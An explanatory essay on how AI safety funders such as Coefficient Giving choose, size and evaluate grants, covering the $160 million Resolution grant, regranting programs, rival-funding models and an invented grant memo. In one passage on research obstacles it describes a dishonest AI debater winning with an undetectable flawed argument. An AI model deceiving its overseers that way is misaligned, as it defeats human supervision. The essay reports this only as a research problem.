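Coefficient Giving's policy of donating equity to the Against Malaria Foundation removes an obvious conflict of interest, but not every one. The foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes a commitment of future equity, so the policy may not cover shares that Moskovitz and Tuna already own. Coefficient also gives the charity large cash grants. If the donated shares rise in value, Coefficient may be able to give the charity less cash and spend the difference elsewhere, which would leave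 Coefficient with a weaker, indirect interest in the companies' success.

### Experience and written criteria

In a 2025 critique, the former head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that AI safety grantmakers know too little about how other foundations work. The critic looked up the staff of five major funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and found nobody who had been a grantmaker outside the effective altruism movement. A few had worked at ordinary nonprofits in other roles.

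The critic had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services. Applicants knew in advance how they would be scored. A housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever couldn't be counted, and the organizers published the results. AI safety funders, by contrast, had never told the critic how many meetings or changes to legislation they expected for their money.

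The critic's group had depended on such funders. Online profiles are a rough guide to skill, and experience with housing grants would be of limited use in judging a theorem. A scoring sheet could still help, especially with organizations that are the only ones of their kind. If grantmakers had to score the quality of the research and the lack of alternatives separately, an outsider who saw the scores would know which one had earned the grant. The critic would let grantmakers overrule the total as long as they explained why in writing.

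### Who checks the funder?

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, evaluates funds it might recommend to its members. In 2023 it examined two that supported AI safety, the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund run by Longview. The first has since announced its closure and Longview is winding down the other, so the evaluations are little help to a donor choosing a fund today. Neither evaluation covered Coefficient. Coefficient's exchange of estimates with GiveWell in 2025 was an outside check, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent for AI safety.

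Coefficient publishes more than most funders in this field. The OpenAI Foundation had still not listed its AI resilience grants by November 1, 2026, and Astralis gives no totals on its website. But Coefficient's public database is missing some grants, including its recent one to Redwood. Coefficient's technical safety team reported that the value per dollar of its grants stayed about the same while its spending rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, but outsiders can't check this. Hazell says that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to publish, and suggests that people considering a grantmaking career ask grantmakers for examples privately.

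| Subject | What an outsider can check | What only the funder can see |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Listed amounts and dates | Refusals, near misses and unlisted grants |
| Reasons | Published explanations | Investigation notes, and any disagreement among staff |
| Grantees | Papers, code and public accounts | Private plans, references and unpublished work |
| Conflicts of interest | The written policy | Who declared a conflict, and who stepped aside |
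| Results | Published successes and failures | Confidential results of either kind |

Outside critics can provide some of the missing evaluation, but many of those who know enough to do so hope for a grant or a job from the same funder. They may speak only anonymously, as Redwood's critics did.

Funders could share some of what they know without publishing it. Muehlhauser explained that a group Coefficient likes may be short of money because it wants other funders, because its next project falls below Coefficient's bar, or because Coefficient hasn't had time to look at its latest plans. He also knew private facts that made him doubt some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees. Larks suggested telling the fund which explanation applied to each applicant. A smaller donor can ask Coefficient which one applies to a single group. If Coefficient hasn't had time to review the group's plans,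 the funding gap is a good reason to give, but a project below the bar needs a closer look.

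## Setting the size and terms of a grant, and paying for alternatives

A funder that decides to support an organization with no rival must also choose how much to give, for how long and on what conditions. These terms affect how easily the funder can end its support later, and they are often the only part of its reasoning that other donors see.

### Five kinds of grant

A full growth grant pays for everything the organization can use well. Leaders can hire without stopping to raise money, and recruits with other offers know the job will last. This suits a group that has good reviews and already knows whom it wants to hire. Redwood, by contrast, grew in 2021 before it had a clear agenda.

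A funder that covers only part of a budget leaves the organization to find the rest elsewhere. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI had five principal supporters in 2025, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. FAR.AI thinks having several funders protects its independence and will help it survive changes in funding. But many reviewers understand the subjects FAR.AI works on, such as how well AI systems withstand attacks. If a funder offers half the budget of a small theory group and nobody else can judge the work, the group may lose half its staff for reasons unrelated to its research. A funder can also give a partial share to signal reservations, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI in 2016.

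A short renewable grant is useful only if the funder has another good use for the money. Suppose an organization produces 10 units of useful research a year if it is strong and 4 if it is weak, and the funder thinks these equally likely. A two-year grant then produces 14 units on average. Now suppose the funder gives a one-year grant, learns from it whether the organization is strong, and could get 7 units a year by funding something else. It will renew the grant only if the organization is strong, so the second year produces 8.5 units on average and the total rises to 15.5. But if the best other use of the money produces only 4 units a year, the funder has no reason to drop even a weak organization, and the shorter grant has no advantage over the two-year one.

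Short grants also make it harder to hire, and staff start looking for other jobs as the end of the grant approaches. A funder can help by explaining at the start what it expects. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for new global health funds offers up to $10 million over up to 24 months for early work. It tells applicants that the funder isn't committing to give more, and that some of them will do better to wind down.

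Releasing part of a grant only when conditions are met lets an organization plan further ahead without committing the funder to the whole amount. Requiring a research result gives the funder a clear point at which to stop, but researchers may choose an easier problem to be sure of meeting the condition. A hiring condition mainly prevents money from going unspent.

An exit grant pays for a group to finish papers, publish its code and give staff time to find work. For a group that spends $1 million a year, an exit grant covering three months of costs would be $250,000. A funder who would otherwise renew for another year, out of reluctance to close the group, would save $750,000.

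| Terms | What another donor can infer |
|---|---|
| Full growth grant | The funder trusts the leaders, and a small donation may change little |
| Partial share | The funder has doubts, or avoids being anyone's only supporter |
| Short renewable grant | The funder wants more evidence, or starts everyone this way |
| Conditional money | The funder is unsure about whatever the condition measures |
| Exit grant | The funder doesn't expect to return, because of the group's work or its own change of strategy |

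Most of these inferences are ambiguous, so it would help other donors if the funder added a sentence of explanation.

### The Resolution grant

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, a full growth grant with conditions. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", and puts it at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit.

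Resolution receives a base of $108 million, which is already within the $100–150 million it had hoped to raise initially. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. Coefficient is the only funder at the start, and Resolution plans to seek larger sums from several sources once it has shown that partly automated research works.

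Both conditions mainly concern whether Resolution can spend the money. If Coefficient releases the $52 million, other donors will learn that Resolution has grown, and perhaps that good researchers wanted to join, but not whether its research has succeeded.

Timaeus and researchers from UK AISI's alignment team formed Resolution in June 2026, originally under the name Sequent. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was UK AISI's chief scientist and had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Daniel Murfet, who led research at Timaeus, had given up a tenured university post to work on singular learning theory. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of launching. A few research directors will choose their own projects and staff, and will report to Irving.

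In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving named six initial research bets:

| Research bet | What the researchers hope to learn |
|---|---|
| Learning theory | How training determines what a model learns, and when to intervene |
| Scalable oversight | How AI systems can help people supervise systems more capable than any person |
| Complexity theory | What such supervision can guarantee when computing power is limited |
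| Personas | Why a model's traits change together, so that training it to write insecure code can also make it admire dictators |
| Agent foundations | How to describe minds that learn, modify themselves and deal with other agents |
| Philosophy | How to think about parts of the other problems |

### The case for one large organization

Resolution argues that small theory groups have not yet changed how companies build their most advanced models, and may have only a few years left to do so. If separate groups share ideas every six months, they get six exchanges in three years, while people in the same building can talk every day. For example, Timaeus's methods might show when to intervene during training but not what behavior to aim for, and researchers in scalable oversight might be able to work that out. A large organization can also spread the cost of security, which AI companies may require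 before they let outsiders use unreleased models.

The plan relies heavily on AI doing much of the research. Proofs are easier to check than most other results, so theory may be easier to automate than experiments. Irving says the companies do hardly any theory, so a funder who wants it done on a large scale can't leave it to them.

Irving also thinks that success in even one area could justify the whole organization. If each of the six bets had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 47%. But the bets are not independent, because they all rely on automation. Suppose automation has a 50% chance of working, and each bet has an independent 20% chance of success if automation works and no chance if it doesn't. Each bet still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 37%, which is still much better than the 10% chance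 of a single bet.

### The case against

Resolution itself raises several of the arguments against it. All its bets could fail, and automation might not work in time, because mistakes are very hard to catch in research that relies on a sense of which questions are promising. It may compete with new organizations for the experienced researchers they need as founders. It doesn't currently plan to hire people early in their careers who need a lot of mentoring, and it expects to raise money more easily than several smaller groups would. It hopes to offset this advantage by recommending smaller groups to funders, and a small part of its grant is for regranting, including to alignment research elsewhere.

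The merger also left donors with fewer groups to compare and fewer independent people to ask. Before it, a donor could ask UK AISI's alignment team for an opinion of Timaeus, and ask people outside both groups about agent foundations. Resolution has since hired five researchers, including Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, for an agent foundations team in the tradition of MIRI. They can still disagree with their colleagues, and one of them, Gillen, writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they don't want their joining to be an endorsement of all Resolution's other work. But they and their colleagues now all depend on the same funder.

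Gillen thinks agent foundations, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. In Irving's most likely scenario, it arrives in two to three years, and Resolution expects to need about two years to reach its planned size. Such a short timeline justifies making the grant quickly, but it also weakens the case for some of the research the grant pays for.

Coefficient could have started with perhaps $30 million and decided on the rest after a year, which would have limited its losses if the merger went badly. But senior researchers might not have left secure jobs for an organization with one year of funding. A longer review would also have had few joint results to assess, because the group had barely begun.

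### What would count as success

Irving describes two ways Resolution could succeed. It might show, through a proof or a small experiment, that one training method avoids a problem and another doesn't, and a company could then try the better method on its own models. Or it might find obstacles serious enough to change what companies do or help them coordinate.

One well-defined obstacle came up in debates that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, where people argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. Irving thinks any method in which AI systems supervise each other could run into this problem once people can no longer check the work, and says there is no good solution yet.

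Since Resolution would count both solutions and obstacles as progress, a donor should decide in advance what would count as failure. One possible set of tests for the end of 2028:

| Result | How a donor might read it |
|---|---|
| A company changes how it trains or supervises models because of Resolution's work | Success |
| A proof that some form of debate defeats such arguments, and experiments that agree | Success, if outside experts find the assumptions realistic |
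| A proof that a wide class of methods can't work, after which a company or government changes its plans | Success |
| Many theorems that nobody outside Resolution uses | Failure so far |
| Automated results that outside reviewers often find to be wrong | Failure of the bet on automation |
| 80 staff, and payment of the full $160 million | Growth, with little evidence about the research |

### Ways to create a comparator

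A funder who doesn't want to depend on one organization can pay for others. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for founders, opened in September 2026 and is too new to have research results. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and testing an idea | $200,000–2 million | 9–18 months |
| Launching an organization | $2–20 million | 18–36 months |
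| Operating on a large scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Not specified |

Founders can apply for the next grant before the current one ends, and some might move up to it after three months. Coefficient Giving is also recruiting talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals.

Tailwind could produce rivals to existing groups as well as new agendas. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* lists ideas it wants to fund and notes that people may already be working on them. But Coefficient strongly recommends that founders first talk to anyone already doing the work, and suggests that they may do better to start a team inside an existing organization. This avoids duplicated effort, but a team inside the main organization working on an agenda is much less useful for comparison.

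UK AISI's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with over £15 million, takes a broader approach. Companies, charities and public agencies later brought the total to £27 million. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants. One went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, which is designing an AI system with a component trained to act as little like an agent as possible. Another supports economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could shape the behavior of AI systems. A third supports researchers at Stanford who want to make the outcome of training more predictable.

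These projects bring new people into alignment research, and some may later be able to review or compete with an established group. But they are too different from each other to compare directly. OpenAI makes a similar case for variety in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, arguing that outside research matters most if today's main methods stop working. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the funding, and says it had no influence over which projects UK AISI chose.

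UK AISI had planned to open a second grant round in the summer of 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A newcomer who planned to apply for a second grant may therefore have to look elsewhere.

With regranting, a new group needs to convince only one of several people who have money to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has around 40 such people, with a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the program began. Three much smaller programs that Manifund describes have made the following grants, shown here with the Alignment Project for comparison:

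| Program | Results so far | Average grant |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 60 grants, £27 million | £450,000 |
| grantmaking.ai | 33 grants from 581 applications, $1 million | about $30,000 |
| Falcon Fund | 5 grants, $140,000 | $28,000 |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | 8 grants from over 100 applications, $132,000 | $16,500 |

A $30,000 grant might pay one person to check an important proof, but it won't fund a rival organization. Halcyon Futures, which helps start organizations and gives nonprofits up to $3 million, has launched 30 organizations and companies that have since raised $500 million. That is good evidence that Halcyon can find people who attract money, but it doesn't show how good their research is.

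A prize pays for a result whoever produces it, so a funder doesn't have to pick a team in advance. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, has also paid $75,000 in prizes for completed research. Funders can find capable outsiders this way, but researchers need another income while they work, and the judges have to recognize a good answer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. Judges can establish whether an inspection has taken place more easily than whether a theory is right.

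Two teams can also work on the same question. Schmidt Sciences, together with David Bau at Northeastern University and the research group NDIF, is running an interpretability competition between a red team and a blue team. On a small theory agenda, a funder could give a second team the same open problem for six months and ask both teams to submit their answers before seeing each other's. Comparing the answers would help the funder tell whether poor results came from a weak group or a hard problem.

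### When a rival is worth the money

Suppose again that an organization is equally likely to be strong, producing 10 units a year, or weak, producing 4. Its funder moves 20% of the first year's money to a new rival with the same odds, independent of the first group's. Each group's output is proportional to its funding, except that the rival produces nothing in its first year. After that year, the rival can use the whole budget, and the funder knows how good both groups are and gives everything to the better one.

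In the first year, the original group produces 80% of its usual 7 units, or 5.6. There is then a 75% chance that at least one group is strong, so each later year produces:

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5

| Total output after | One organization | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 7 | 5.6 |
| Two years | 14 | 14.1 |
| Three years | 21 | 22.6 |

Funding the rival loses 1.4 units in the first year and gains 1.5 in each year after that, so the funder breaks even after about 23 months. If the research stops mattering before then, because companies have already built the systems it was meant for, funding the rival was a mistake. A funder who thinks the research is equally likely to matter for one year or three can expect an average gain of only 0.1 units.

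The result also depends on the other assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Gain from the rival after three years |
|---|---|
| None | +1.6 |
| The rival is productive from the start | +3.0 |
| The funder needs two years to tell which group is better, and the rival keeps 20% of the money until then | +0.1 |
| The rival has only a 20% chance of being strong | −0.2 |
| Both groups are always equally good | −1.4 |

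If AI helps newcomers learn a subject faster, the case for funding a rival gets stronger even as the time available shrinks. The last row could describe an agenda whose difficulty matters much more than who works on it, but a funder who learned this might drop the agenda.

A funder with money to spare could support a rival group without cutting the first group's budget. But if the rival's founder has to come from the first group, as seems likely when an agenda has only three researchers, the first group will still produce less.

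### A model grant memo

Sandpiper Research is an invented group of four people trying to prove when an AI system will keep its goals while training its successor. Nobody else works on the question. A funder's memo from December 2026 might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | $3 million over two years, to grow from four researchers to eight. |
| Recommendation | $1.2 million for 2027, enough for the present team and one hire. A separate $200,000 for two university researchers to attempt the same proof. Another $300,000 in reserve for an exit grant. |
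| Alternatives | Paying the full request: three of the four hires would extend a proof that doesn't exist yet. An interpretability group studying the same risk: slightly better research, but two other funders already want to support it. Waiting a year: the founder has a job offer from an AI company and would probably take it. |
| Without this grant | 20% chance that another funder pays within six months. |
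| Reviews | Six people asked, two declined. Two reviewers who accept the agenda's premises put the chance that success would help at 30% and 25%. Two who reject the premises put it at 5% and 3%. All four gave the group a 35–50% chance of completing its main proof by the end of 2028. |
| Scores | Quality of research: 6 out of 10. Lack of alternatives: 9 out of 10. |
| Predictions | By September 30, 2027, a proof for systems that train one successor (60%). By December 31, 2027, an experiment on a small model that agrees with the theory (40%), and use of a result by someone outside the group (25%). |
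| Stopping conditions | No renewal if, by September 30, Sandpiper has neither the first proof nor an explanation of the failure that at least two reviewers accept. If the university pair gets further with a sixth of the money, offer the renewal to them instead. Stop payments if the founder leaves. |
| Exit | Three months of costs, provided that Sandpiper publishes its code, notes and partial proofs. |
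| Note to other donors | The lack of alternatives decided this grant. With a similar group on the same agenda, the funder would have declined. Sandpiper could use $250,000 for a second hire after the first proof, but not before. |
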